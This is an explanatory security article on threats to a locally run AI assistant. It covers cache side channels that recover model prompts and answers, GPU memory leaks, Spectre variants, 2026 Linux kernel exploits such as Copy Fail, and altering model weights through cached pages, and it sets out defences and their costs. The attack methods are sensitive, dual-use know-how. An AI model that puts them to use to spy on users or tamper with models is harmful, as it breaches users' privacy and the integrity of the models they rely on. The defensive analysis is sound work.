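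Both methods reveal which memory locations a program reads, but not their contents, so they can expose text only if the program reads different locations for different text. Fast versions of the AES cipher had this problem. They looked up values in tables at positions that depended on secret data, and attackers could work out the key from the cache. A local model's software makes two such lookups for nearly every token it writes, one to turn the token into text and one to feed it back into the model. Each study exploits one of these lookups.

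### Watching tokens go into the model

Gao and colleagues monitored the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the model's vocabulary. Since llama.cpp maps the weights file into memory by default, a spying program can share the table's physical pages by mapping the same file read-only. It then applies Flush+Reload to one address in each row, or about 32,000 addresses for a model such as Llama 2. If the row for "clinic" is in the cache, the model has probably just processed "clinic".

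The model's answer is easier to recover than the prompt. The model processes its output one token at a time, so the spy sees those tokens in order. It processes the prompt's tokens in a batch, which gives the spy the words without their order.

The raw signal also contains many errors. Recent Intel processors load data before a program requests it, which at first gave the researchers 5.6 million false hits a second. After finding a way around this, they used timing to deal with the remaining errors. The model wrote about 100 tokens a second at a steady pace on their test machine, so a hit between two expected tokens was probably false, and no hit when a token was due meant that the spy had missed one. They trained one language model to correct the output, using artificial examples with the same timing, and another to put the prompt's words in order using the reconstructed answer. The spy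 never had to send the victim's model a prompt.

The reconstructed answers had an average edit distance of 5.2 per cent from the originals, or about one character in twenty. For prompts the figure was 17.3 per cent. Reconstructed answers and prompts both scored about 98 per cent on average for similarity in meaning.

The meaning score overstates how well the attack recovers prompts. In a separate test, the researchers guessed prompts from the reconstructed answers alone and still scored 91.5 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent when the cache data about the prompt was included. In longer prompts, of about 200 tokens, roughly two-thirds of the characters were wrong, although the topic was usually preserved.

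An agent's prompts are much longer than that. If the assistant on the example machine reads a letter from a clinic, the spy would probably get the letter as a jumble of words, but the name of a disease or drug can be revealing on its own. The spy would get the assistant's summary of the letter nearly word for word.

The attack works only if the spy can read the weights file, the server shares the file's pages, and the main processor does the embedding lookup. Gao and colleagues tested ten programs with default settings. All ten leaked when the model ran on the main processor, and nine, including llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, still leaked when it used a graphics card. The tenth, Hugging Face's Transformers, did the lookup on the card, where the spy cannot observe it through the processor's caches.

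Weiss and colleagues think the last condition fails more often. They write that when a model fits entirely in graphics memory, its embedding table stays there too and the leak disappears. The nine successful attacks are better evidence than this general remark, though newer versions of the programs may behave differently.

### Watching text come out

Weiss and colleagues wanted an attack that didn't depend on where the embedding table is, so they targeted the step that turns tokens back into text. The main processor does this step even when the whole model is on the graphics card. The server looks up each token's number in a table of text fragments. That table is private to the server, so Flush+Reload can't monitor it, and Prime+Probe on its own picks up too much activity from everything else on the computer.

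The researchers combined the two methods. To find out when a lookup is about to happen, the spy uses Flush+Reload on the shared library code that reads the table. It then uses Prime+Probe on the 64 sets of the first-level cache during the few microseconds that matter. In a test with 1.2 million lookups, the spy detected 97.7 per cent of them with no false alarms.

Each core has its own first-level cache, so the spy has to run on the same core as the server at the same time. Simultaneous multithreading, which Intel calls Hyper-Threading, makes this possible by letting one core run two threads at once.

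The set that a lookup touches depends on the token's number *r*, the size *E* of a table entry in bytes, and the page size *P*, which is 4,096 bytes:

*c* = ((*r* × *E* mod *P*) >> 6) & 63

The product *r* × *E* is the entry's distance from the start of the table. The remainder after dividing it by 4,096 is the entry's position within a page. ">> 6" divides by 64 and drops the fraction, which gives the cache line number, and "& 63" keeps the result between 0 and 63.

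With an illustrative entry size of 40 bytes, two neighbouring tokens work out like this:

- Token 1000 starts 40,000 bytes into the table. The remainder is 3,136, and 3,136 divided by 64 is exactly 49.
- Token 1001 starts at 40,040 bytes. The remainder is 3,176, which divided by 64 is about 49.6, so the result is again 49.

Tokens 1000 and 1001 both fall in cache set 49, and because the pattern repeats every 512 tokens, so do tokens 1512 and 1513. A spy who sees activity in that set can't tell them apart. In a vocabulary of 32,000, about 500 tokens share each set. Identifying one token takes about 15 bits of information, and knowing which of the 64 sets it is in supplies at most 6. A classifier trained to name tokens from single measurements was right less than 1 per cent of the time.

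An attacker can infer most of the missing information from context. After "take one tablet twice a", only a few words make sense, and probably only one of them is in the set the spy observed. The researchers sorted tokens into 64 groups with similar cache traces, wrote each answer as a sequence of group symbols, and trained a language model to translate the symbols into English or code. The model translated 32 tokens at a time, using its reconstruction of each segment as context for the next.

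For complete answers, the attack succeeded in 57 to 87 per cent of cases on general conversations (the UltraChat dataset), 60 to 93 per cent on medical advice (ChatDoctor) and 49 to 96 per cent on programming (Code-Alpaca). Results within each dataset varied with the model, software and computer. Llama-3 was harder to read than Phi-3-mini, the other model tested, in every comparison. Its vocabulary is four times as large, and about 2,000 of its tokens share each set.

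The standard for success was lenient. An AI judge decided whether each reconstruction conveyed the gist, and it was told to accept partial or noisy matches. It accepted one passage in which fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome had become "cyanobacteria and fungi". In one of the best configurations, though, the attack reconstructed the opening segment of 36 per cent of the medical answers without error. Both the perfect and the badly wrong reconstructions read fluently, so an attacker would have trouble telling them apart.

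### How well it works outside the laboratory

Those figures come from cache traces that the researchers recorded token by token and then arranged to match existing answers. When they ran the whole attack on a live OpenClaw agent using Phi-3-mini, they recovered the gist of 30 per cent of opening segments, against 62 per cent in the comparable laboratory test. The main experiments used an 8th-generation Intel laptop and an 11th-generation Intel desktop. On a 13th-generation Intel processor, the attack recovered 32 to 38 per cent of opening segments. Neither this study nor the one by Gao and colleagues tested AMD or Apple processors.

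The attack works only if multithreading is on, as it usually is on computers that have it. Since the 12th generation, Intel's consumer processors have combined two kinds of core, and only the faster kind supports multithreading. The spy gets nothing while the server is running on a slower core.

The spy must also profile the server before it can read anything. It sends its own prompts and matches the cache traces with the known answers. With 250 requests to repeat chosen words, this took about six minutes. To draw less attention, an attacker could instead send about 7,650 ordinary questions, which took three hours and gave almost the same accuracy. The profile works only until the server restarts, because restarting changes the table's layout in memory.

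If the owner of a home computer switches it off every night, the attacker would need a new profile each day. The attacker would also have to train new reconstruction models, which took the researchers up to six hours for opening segments and four days for the rest on a workstation graphics card. The attacker can train them elsewhere and decode recordings later, so a restart does not protect conversations that have already been recorded. This takes a lot of work for each victim, so it makes sense only against someone whose conversations are especially valuable.

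The embedding attack is the greater danger to the example machine, but it is also much easier to prevent. It recovers answers more accurately, needs no profile, works from any core and recovers prompts too.

Some other leaks depend on the model or its settings. Weiss and colleagues describe MoEcho, an attack that infers text from which experts a mixture-of-experts model activates. Another attack partly recovered secret access keys, but only when the model used a non-default form of memory shared between the processor and the graphics card.

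None of these attacks adds much if the spy can simply read a plain-text log of the prompts.

### Data left behind on a graphics card

An earlier attack read data directly from the graphics card instead of inferring it from timing. Graphics processors contain a small, fast scratch space called local memory. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that several manufacturers' devices did not clear this memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. The program that reads it can be less than ten lines long.

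On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, each query leaked about 181 megabytes. The researchers first used leaked pieces of the weights to identify the model, which an attacker could then download. They then needed only the inputs to the model's last layer, about 4 kilobytes per token. With those and the downloaded weights, they could compute the last step and read the answer as the model wrote it, with a few wrong or missing words. They had replaced one of llama.cpp's arithmetic routines with a version that kept these inputs in local memory, so the demonstration does not show that the standard program leaked its answers as completely.

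In January 2024, AMD confirmed that its devices were still affected. Apple had fixed its M3 and A17 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices. Nvidia and Arm said their products were not affected. Manufacturers may have released fixes since then, so anyone with an AMD card or an older Mac can check the current security notice for that device.

### Attacks on the processor's guesses

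Cache timing normally shows only which addresses a program used, but speculative-execution attacks can reveal the data stored there. When a processor reaches a branch, where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready, it predicts which way the program will go and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it loaded in the meantime stays in the cache.

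In a Spectre v2 attack, a spy program trains the processor to mispredict which code the kernel will run next. The processor then briefly runs kernel code that reads a secret and accesses an address that depends on it. The spy program times the cache to find out which address that was, which reveals part of the secret. The Linux kernel can normally access all physical memory, so an attack that can read any kernel address could also read the agent's decrypted notes and the key to its memory store.

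Processor makers and operating-system developers have added defences since Spectre became public in 2018, but researchers have repeatedly found gaps in them. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, October 2024) described how one process could attack another on recent Intel cores, because a command meant to erase the processor's stored predictions left some of them in place. In 2025, VUSec's *Training Solo* showed that the kernel's own code could mistrain the predictor. One of the flaws affects Intel Core processors of the 9th to 11th generations, and Intel and the Linux developers have released fixes. *dfence* (2026) cites two attacks on Apple processors, SLAP and FLOP, which exploit wrong predictions about memory addresses and about the data that a read will return.

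The most thoroughly documented recent attack on a consumer processor was published in August 2026, in Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*. The usual defences clean or isolate the processor's predictions before the kernel uses them, but there is always a short gap between the cleaning and the use. *TONTOU* exploits that gap with interrupts, brief pauses in which the computer handles events such as a timer running out. An ordinary program can set a timer and, if the timing is precise enough, make the kernel contaminate the predictions again just after cleaning them.

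They carried out the complete attack on an AMD Zen 2 processor, which 快科技's *快更新！AMD警告新漏洞18分钟读取密码文件* (2026) identifies as a Ryzen 7 4700G, a desktop chip. With all the standard defences on, the program read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92 per cent accuracy. It found the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, taking an average of 18 minutes.

At that speed, reading a gibibyte would take more than six years, so an attacker cannot copy all of the computer's memory and search it later. Reading a 32-byte encryption key would take about six seconds, plus time to reread it and correct errors. Finding the key is harder. Trujillo and Yan found one particular file without knowing its location beforehand, but they did not try this on an AI assistant.

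AMD lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, which covers most Ryzen desktops up to the 7000 series. A Linux fix is available through normal updates. On Intel processors, the researchers caused wrong guesses in the kernel but did not build a complete attack, and Intel (2026) plans no new guidance. The Hacker News (2026) places the risk on shared systems because the attack requires local code, but a malicious program on a home computer also meets that requirement.

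On 29 September 2026, VUSec disclosed another Spectre v2 attack, called Branch Target Reuse. It exploits compilers that produce machine code while a program is running. Web browsers, many programming languages and the Linux kernel include such compilers. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attack affects processors from all three companies. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that it can leak the hash of the administrator's password in minutes.

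Virtual machines do not always stop these attacks. VMScape, a 2025 attack from ETH Zurich, let a malicious virtual machine read its host's memory. Processors with the underlying weaknesses include AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

### Which defences are worth their cost?

Owners can close many speculative-execution leaks by installing updates, because vendors treat these leaks as flaws and release fixes. Updates to the processor or operating system are unlikely to stop the two attacks on model text, because those attacks use caches that are working as designed. Stopping them requires changing the software that runs the model or denying the spying program the access it needs.

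| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups that touch the same addresses for every token | Both attacks on model text, if it covers both tables | Speculative-execution attacks | Small for the text table, larger for the embedding table |
| Unshared pages for the weights | The embedding attack, unless the system merges identical pages | The attack on the text table | 17 per cent slower loading, and about 32 per cent more memory with two or more copies running |
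| Multithreading off | The attack on the text table | The embedding attack | 25 to 35 per cent of performance |
| System and firmware updates | Known speculative-execution attacks that have fixes | Both attacks on model text | Depends on the fix |
| A separate computer for the assistant | All of these, if no untrusted program runs there | Attacks over the network | A second computer |

The server could remove the leak at its source by reading every entry of a table on each lookup and keeping only the one it needs. The cache would then look the same whatever the token was. Neither study tested this, but a rough calculation suggests that it would add little delay for the text table. With 128,000 entries of 40 bytes, the table is about 5 megabytes. The memory in the desktop that Gao and colleagues used can deliver at most about 51 gigabytes a second, so reading the table would take about a tenth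 of a millisecond. At 100 tokens a second, that adds 1 per cent to the time per token. Developers would also have to check that the code handling the text afterwards doesn't leak it in the same way.

The embedding table is much bigger, at about 330 megabytes for the same vocabulary with 4,096 five-bit numbers per token. Reading all of it would add more than six milliseconds to every token. It would be better to do the lookup on the graphics card, as Transformers does. This would use a few hundred megabytes of graphics memory, but attacks on the main processor's caches couldn't reach the lookup. Gao and colleagues suggest that attacks on the card's own caches might eventually work.

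Owners don't have to wait for developers to do this. They can tell llama.cpp not to map the weights file, so that the server loads a private copy. On a computer with one user and one server, this doesn't use extra memory for multiple copies, and stopping the more accurate attack is worth the slower loading. Owners can also run the server under its own account and let only that account read the weights file. A spy could download an identical file, but its copy would be in different physical pages. Gao and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the system decides which programs may share the file's pages, but the local model software they studied did not provide it.

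The text table is harder to protect. Shuffling it or restarting the server makes an existing profile useless, but the spy can make a new one in minutes. Requiring a key for the server's port should help more, because the spy could no longer send the prompts it needs for profiling. The key must be stored where the spy can't read it, which again means a separate account.

Turning off multithreading stops the spy from sharing a first-level cache with the server. Weiss and colleagues cite a general loss of 25 to 35 per cent in processor performance. A model that runs mainly on the graphics card would probably slow down less, but the owner's games and other programs could suffer. For most home users this is too much to give up to stop an attack that recovered the gist of fewer than a third of opening segments from a live agent.

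Intel's server processors can reserve part of the last-level cache for one program, but its consumer processors generally can't. The nearest substitute is to run untrusted programs in a virtual machine. If the virtual machine has no access to the weights file or the server's port, a spying program inside it can't carry out either attack on model text in the usual way. VMScape is a reason to keep the host updated and to use a separate computer for the most valuable conversations.

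## What survives a kernel or firmware exploit?

An attacker who controls the kernel can read and change almost everything on the computer, so none of the assistant's four claims can be trusted any longer. Only what the kernel cannot reach survives: data encrypted under a key that isn't in use, records already on another computer, and keys that never leave a separate chip. Such attackers became harder to dismiss in 2026, when researchers published a series of exploits that gave ordinary programs control of Linux. They found several of the flaws using AI.

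### How Copy Fail gives a program root

In a privilege escalation attack, an ordinary program gains the powers of root or the kernel. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a logic error in the kernel's cryptography code, allows this without faulty memory or lucky timing. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the error to three changes made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each was reasonable by itself, but together they let any user write four chosen bytes into the page cache's copy of any file they could read.

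Permission to read a file is normally harmless. Everyone can read the sudo program, for example, but only root can change it. Sudo and some similar programs run as root whoever starts them, because they act for the administrator after checking a password. The kernel takes their code from the page cache, so an attacker who has altered the cached copy can get their own code to run as root. The same 732-byte script did this on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE, and the flaw affects essentially every Linux distribution released since 2017. Two earlier exploits were less reliable. Dirty Cow (2016) depended on a race condition in the kernel and sometimes crashed the machine, and Dirty Pipe (2022) worked only on certain versions.

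The file on disk never changes, because the kernel has no record that the cached copy needs saving. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) warns that file-integrity checks therefore still pass, which is true of checks that read the disk directly or run after a reboot. But normal reads return the altered copy, as Im notes, so a hash computed in the usual way while that copy is in memory should reveal the change. A later examination of the disk may find nothing, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026).

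The security company Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026. Kernel developers fixed it in the main version of Linux on 1 April, and Theori published the details and the script on 29 April. On that day, kernel lines before 6.18 still lacked the fix, as sam (2026) pointed out on the Openwall security mailing list. By 30 April, UCLA was relaying reports of real attacks, and the University of Toronto reported 91 known exploit programs.

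The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, according to Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · “Copy Fail”* (2026), although the activity Microsoft reported at that stage was preliminary testing. CISA gave federal agencies until 15 May to deal with it. RHEL users were still waiting for a patch on 4 May, according to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)*.

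Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, suspected that the kernel's cryptography code might mishandle cached pages of read-only files. A prompt of a few sentences described this suspicion to Xint Code, the company's AI tool, which then searched the code for about an hour. Copy Fail was the most severe flaw it found.

### The flaws that followed

Dirty Frag became public on 7 May, when no official patches existed, according to University of Toronto's *Linux kernel privilege escalation vulnerability “Dirty Flag”* (2026). Its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, chained two flaws that also write to the page cache. Kim had agreed to wait for patches, but an unrelated third party broke the embargo, according to Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*. Fragnesia, a separate bug in the same part of the kernel, followed six days later. James (2026), in *Linux kernel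 LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, passed on advice from Fragnesia's finders that the Dirty Frag workaround also stopped it.

In October, a fourth flaw of this type was found in code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, posted its report to public mailing lists before developers had merged a fix. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the public exploit gave root access on current versions of Debian and Ubuntu, though nobody had yet reported attacks. Kernel developers had fixed individual bugs, but the underlying mistake, letting other code write to cached pages of read-only files, kept reappearing.

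Another exploit, Bad Epoll, depends on two parts of the kernel freeing the same memory within a window of six processor instructions. It is still reliable, and SC Media's *‘Bad Epoll’ vulnerability allows root access on Linux and Android* (2026) reports that it works even from inside the sandbox where Chrome processes web pages, though an attacker would first need a browser flaw to run code there. GhostLock had been in the kernel since 2011. It gives root in about five seconds and succeeds 97 per cent of the time, according to Whittaker's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (2026).

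Attackers can exploit two of the new flaws without running a program on the machine. One, CVE-2026-98432, is in the code that sets up network connections. Anthropic's AI model wrote an exploit for it that gives a stranger root on servers that accept multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. *Claude findet Root-Lücke im Linux-Netzwerkstack* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attack took 53 minutes in the demonstration. A failed attempt doesn't crash the computer, so an attacker can keep trying.

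This flaw may matter to people who open their model server to a network. Go programs accept multipath connections by default from Go 1.24, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Ollama is written in Go, so a stranger could gain root through an exposed Ollama server on an unpatched kernel, even if Ollama itself has no flaw. This is an inference, and there is no report of such an attack.

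The other remote flaw, NFS2ROOT, affects only machines that share files through a Linux system called NFS. OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026) describes how the company's AI tool used the flaw to get a root shell without human help.

| Flaw | Made public | What the attacker needs | Who or what found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | April 2026 | Any program on the machine | A researcher's idea and an AI search |
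| Dirty Frag | May 2026 | Any program on the machine | Hyunwoo Kim |
| Fragnesia | May 2026 | Any program on the machine | William Bowling with the V12 team |
| Bad Epoll | July 2026 | Any program on the machine | Jaeyoung Chung, after an AI model had missed it |
| GhostLock | July 2026 | Any program on the machine | Nebula Security's AI tool |
| CVE-2026-98432 | October 2026 | A network connection to a multipath TCP server | Anthropic's AI model |
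| NFS2ROOT | November 2026 | A network connection to an NFS server | OpenSec's AI tool and, independently, a French government researcher |

Windows and macOS have such flaws too. In April 2025, Microsoft fixed one in a Windows logging driver that a ransomware group had already used to gain full control of computers. Im mentions that Theori's researchers found critical flaws in XNU, the macOS kernel. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) includes a one-click attack on Apple's Safari browser and a way to disable Windows machines remotely, which is much less than controlling them. Microsoft and Apple send kernel fixes directly to their users, but a Linux fix must first pass from the kernel's developers to each distribution, which can take weeks.

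### The model's weights are a cached file too

Copy Fail could write to the cached copy of any readable file, including one that holds a model's weights. llama.cpp maps that file into memory by default, so layers that run on the CPU use weights directly from the cached pages. A program could therefore have used Copy Fail to alter the model. This is an inference from how the software works, not a reported attack.

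In the simple 4-bit format described earlier, a block of 32 weights takes up 18 bytes, two for the shared scale and 16 for the weights. A single four-byte write could replace the scale and four of the weights. Unlike someone using RowHammer, the attacker could choose the exact values and would not need weak memory cells. Guo and colleagues planted two false answers in an 8-bit model with four chosen bit flips, which this attacker could make in at most four writes.

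An attacker could also become root and rewrite the weights file, but altering the cached copy leaves the file on disk intact. If the attacker altered the cached copy before the server copied its layers to the graphics card, the card would receive the altered weights too. The owner can block direct changes to the cached copy by letting only the server's account read the file, which also stops another program from watching the embedding table. This does not help once the attacker has root.

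### The four claims after a kernel exploit

Conversations no longer stay private, because the attacker can read the agent's memory, the copies of old prompts that the server left behind and, through the driver, the KV cache on the graphics card. If the memory store is open, the attacker can also take its key. A closed store stays unreadable if the key is no longer on the machine, for instance because the agent derives it from a passphrase and wipes it after use. But an attacker who stays on the machine can record the passphrase the next time the owner types it. Keeping sensitive notes in a separate store with its own passphrase limits the loss, because the owner may not open that store for weeks.

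The owner also can't tell whether the model has been altered. The attacker can change the weights wherever they are stored and make the hashing program report the expected result. To check the file on disk, the owner has to start the computer from a clean USB stick or connect the disk to another machine. Even then, a correct hash doesn't show which weights were in memory when the assistant wrote earlier answers.

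After a kernel or firmware exploit, the agent's permissions no longer limit what can happen on the computer. An attacker with root can open every file directly, including those outside the agent's permitted folders. Limits enforced by other computers still hold. If the mail service gave the agent a login that can only read messages, the attacker can't send mail with it. A bank that requires confirmation on the owner's phone will still require it.

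After a kernel or firmware exploit, the logs may be false, including their hash chain. If the agent regularly sent the latest fingerprint to another computer, the owner can still prove what the log contained when the agent sent the last fingerprint before the attack. Later entries are worthless as evidence. But an owner who doesn't know when the attack began can't tell where the reliable part of the log ends.

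Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that stores keys and signs data without revealing them. An attacker cannot copy such a key, so the owner doesn't have to replace it after an exploit. But Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, point out that someone with kernel control can have the TPM sign arbitrary data. A forged log signed this way would look genuine. The TPM protects the memory store even less if it releases the key to the agent, because the key is then in main memory, where the attacker can read it.

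### Why a container fails and a virtual machine may not

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Containers share the host's kernel and page cache, so a program inside one can use Copy Fail to alter files that the host or other containers also use. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026) lists AI agents with shell access among the programs that can cross the container boundary. The standard restrictions of Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, did not block the exploit.

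Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, a page of advice for administrators by the flaw's finders, gives single-user laptops and workstations the lowest priority for patching, because the only user already owns the machine. It gives services that run agents in sandboxes a high priority. A home computer whose agent runs downloaded code in a container fits both descriptions, but it should get the high priority because the exploit removes the protection the owner set up against possibly hostile code.

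A program that uses Copy Fail inside a virtual machine becomes root only in that machine. Even if the host has the same bug, the program cannot exploit it the same way, because its requests go to the virtual machine's own kernel. To escape the virtual machine, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) or in the hardware beneath it, as in the VMScape attack.

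A virtual machine protects only what is kept outside it. WSL2, the feature that runs Linux on Windows, uses a lightweight virtual machine, so a program with root in WSL2 does not control the Windows kernel. By default, however, WSL2 gives Linux programs access to the owner's Windows drives, so a hostile program can read documents there without any exploit.

On the example machine, it makes sense to keep the model server on the host, where it can use the graphics card, and to run the agent's riskier commands in a virtual machine. If programs in the virtual machine can reach the model server, they can send it malformed requests that exploit flaws like those Cyera found in llama.cpp, which gives them another way to escape. Letting only the agent talk to the server removes that route.

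### What secure boot and measured boot protect

Copy Fail's change to a cached file disappears on reboot, but a program with root access can install itself on the disk and run each time the computer starts. Reinstalling the operating system from a clean source removes it. Malware in the firmware is harder to remove because the firmware is stored in a chip on the motherboard. LoJax, discovered in 2018, wrote itself into the motherboard's firmware chip and survived reinstalling Windows and replacing the disk.

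Secure boot is one of two mechanisms that protect the computer as it starts. Each stage checks the digital signature on the next stage's code and runs that code only if the signature is valid. On Linux this generally covers the boot loader, the kernel and its drivers, but not ordinary programs such as the agent.

Measured boot only keeps a record. Before each stage starts, the computer hashes its code and sends the result, *m*, to a register in the TPM. The chip combines it with the register's old value and stores the hash of the two:

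*new value* = *H*(*old value* ‖ *m*)

Here *H* is a hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. If the register starts at zero and the computer measures boot loader *A* and then kernel *B*, the final value is *H*(*H*(0 ‖ *A*) ‖ *B*). If malware replaces the boot loader, the first step gives a different result, and an attacker cannot feasibly find a later measurement that restores the expected value. The TPM can also hold the disk key and release it only when the registers have the right values, so the disk stays locked if the boot loader has changed.

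Neither mechanism detects Copy Fail, because the attack happens after the computer has started with a genuine kernel and correct signatures and measurements. By then the TPM has released the disk key.

Both mechanisms also depend on the firmware, which can itself have flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI model found in EDK II, the open-source code that most server firmware is built on. The fix could take months to reach the machines in use. Many home PCs also have firmware derived from EDK II, but they don't necessarily have this flaw.

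A firmware flaw disclosed in December 2025 affected some consumer motherboards from ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI. The firmware showed protection against direct memory access as on, but it had not set up the IOMMU properly early in startup. An attacker with physical access could plug in a device that read or changed memory before the operating system loaded. The makers released firmware updates, which owners usually have to install themselves. An owner who turns on the IOMMU as a defence against RowHammer should also install these updates.

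On some older computers, an attacker who controls the kernel can directly access the firmware's memory. Four Signals' *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026) describes a tool by Christopher Domas that changes how the memory controller of certain AMD processors assigns addresses. Protected memory then appears at addresses that the processor's checks don't cover. The tool uses a kernel module, and loading one normally requires root. The processors date from the early 2010s, so few people will be running a useful model on one.

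### Reporting memory faults to another computer

Measured boot records software, so it does not detect RowHammer. In March 2026, Herrmann and colleagues proposed HammerWatch, which records signs of hammering in a TPM register and lets another computer inspect the record, a kind of remote check called attestation.

HammerWatch collects the error reports that ECC memory produces when bits flip and the alerts that newer DDR5 memory can raise when a program activates one row too often. It adds each report or alert to the register using the same formula as measured boot. The other computer, the verifier, sends a fresh random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the register's value. The verifier then recalculates the value from the log. It trusts the machine only if the log contains fewer than three error reports and fewer than three alerts.

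The log is useful because the errors that attackers cause while searching for weak cells enter it before the attackers control the kernel. After that, they can stop new entries but can't erase old ones. To prevent them from starting a fresh, innocent-looking log, the verifier supplies a secret value after each reboot. The computer mixes it into the register, then deletes the value before any attack can begin.

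The verifier made no mistakes in 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious runs, but the tests used synthetic memory accesses, simulated row alerts and artificially injected ECC errors. The result is good evidence that the protocol works but weak evidence that it would recognise real attacks. There is no agreed way to tell hammering from ordinary memory faults, and the threshold of three is a cautious guess.

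HammerWatch would do little to protect the example machine. Most home PCs lack ECC main memory, and current hardware doesn't pass the row alerts on to software. The prototype monitors main memory, so it would miss attacks on a graphics card. A software exploit such as Copy Fail causes no memory errors. Rebooting also resets the register, so malware that survives a restart begins with a clean record. Herrmann and colleagues assume that some other tool detects such malware.

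They also don't aim to protect a single machine, only to stop other computers from trusting one that an attacker has taken over. An owner could, for example, set up a second computer that refuses to share files with the assistant's machine after a bad report, but someone would have to maintain it.

### Attackers who can open the case

Physical attacks on memory have become cheap. In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, researchers put a small device between a DDR5 memory module and its slot, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack defeats the protected areas of memory offered by all three major chipmakers, takes about three minutes, and requires control of the kernel as well as physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that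 AMD plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. This matters most for designs that rely on protected memory to keep data from whoever controls the computer. A typical home assistant is not one of these designs, and an intruder who can open the case while the computer is running may have easier ways to read its memory.

### Does cheaper bug-finding change the case for excluding kernel exploits?

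Kernel flaws are becoming easier to find and use, which weakens the argument designers could once make that a working exploit was too valuable to waste on a home user. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that one researcher at Anthropic found five kernel flaws with an AI coding tool, including one that dated from 2003. A good exploit is still worth money, though. Google paid $92,337 for Bad Epoll, according to gHale (2026) in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*.

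Attackers can also use flaws that are already public. In March 2026, the security company Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for a flaw that the developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, had announced three days earlier. After about four hours of work, Claude produced one that gave root access over the network, according to Calif's *MAD Bugs*. A published fix can now be turned into an attack within a day, which puts anyone who hasn't installed it at risk.

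Many people can't install a fix right away. The fix for Copy Fail was public for four weeks before the announcement, and anyone who studied it in that time could have worked out what it repaired. Fixes for CVE-2026-98432 were available to kernel developers by late October, but Ubuntu and RHEL had not released a corrected kernel by October 29.

AI also helps defenders. It has found flaws that human reviewers missed for 9, 11, 12 and 15 years, and fewer old flaws should remain as developers fix them. In one encouraging case, Jérémy Jean of ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, independently found NFS2ROOT and wrote the fix, which came out on 20 November, five days before OpenSec described its exploit. OpenSec had privately reported the flaw in September, according to *NFS2Root vulnerability exposes Linux file servers to unauthenticated remote root access* (Paul, 2026).

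However, finding flaws is only half the work. According to Red Hat, people must still spend time checking which reports are real and repairing the flaws at scale. AI tools also miss flaws. Anthropic's Mythos model found one flaw in the kernel code that contains Bad Epoll but missed Bad Epoll itself. That bug affects only kernels from version 6.4 onwards, so developers are still adding exploitable mistakes while others fix old ones.

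To shorten the dangerous period, the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed a "killswitch" that would let administrators disable a faulty kernel function until a patch arrives. A reader quotes the proposal in the comments on Schneier on Security's Copy Fail post. Other commenters there disagree about how much such flaws endanger single-user machines. One calls them low-priority on a desktop, and another replies that an attacker who can take over one such machine can take over many.

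The first commenter is right only about a program that can already reach everything it needs under the owner's account. There is also evidence that criminals and spies use kernel flaws. *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that CISA added three more Linux kernel flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in September. The list doesn't show how many victims were home users.

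An assistant's designer still can't stop an attacker who controls the kernel, so it is reasonable to exclude kernel exploits from the attacks the assistant claims to defend against. But the designer can no longer justify that exclusion by calling kernel exploits rare. It now depends on the owner installing kernel updates promptly. On Linux, a new kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, so a computer that runs a model server day and night can remain vulnerable for weeks after its owner downloads the fix.

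## How should the remaining risk be written down, and why does it matter?

The claim "your conversations stay private" is false for every local assistant, because anyone who controls the kernel can read them. A designer can make the claim useful by specifying the attacker, for example by saying that a program running under a second account without administrator rights cannot open the owner's conversation files or send requests to the model server.

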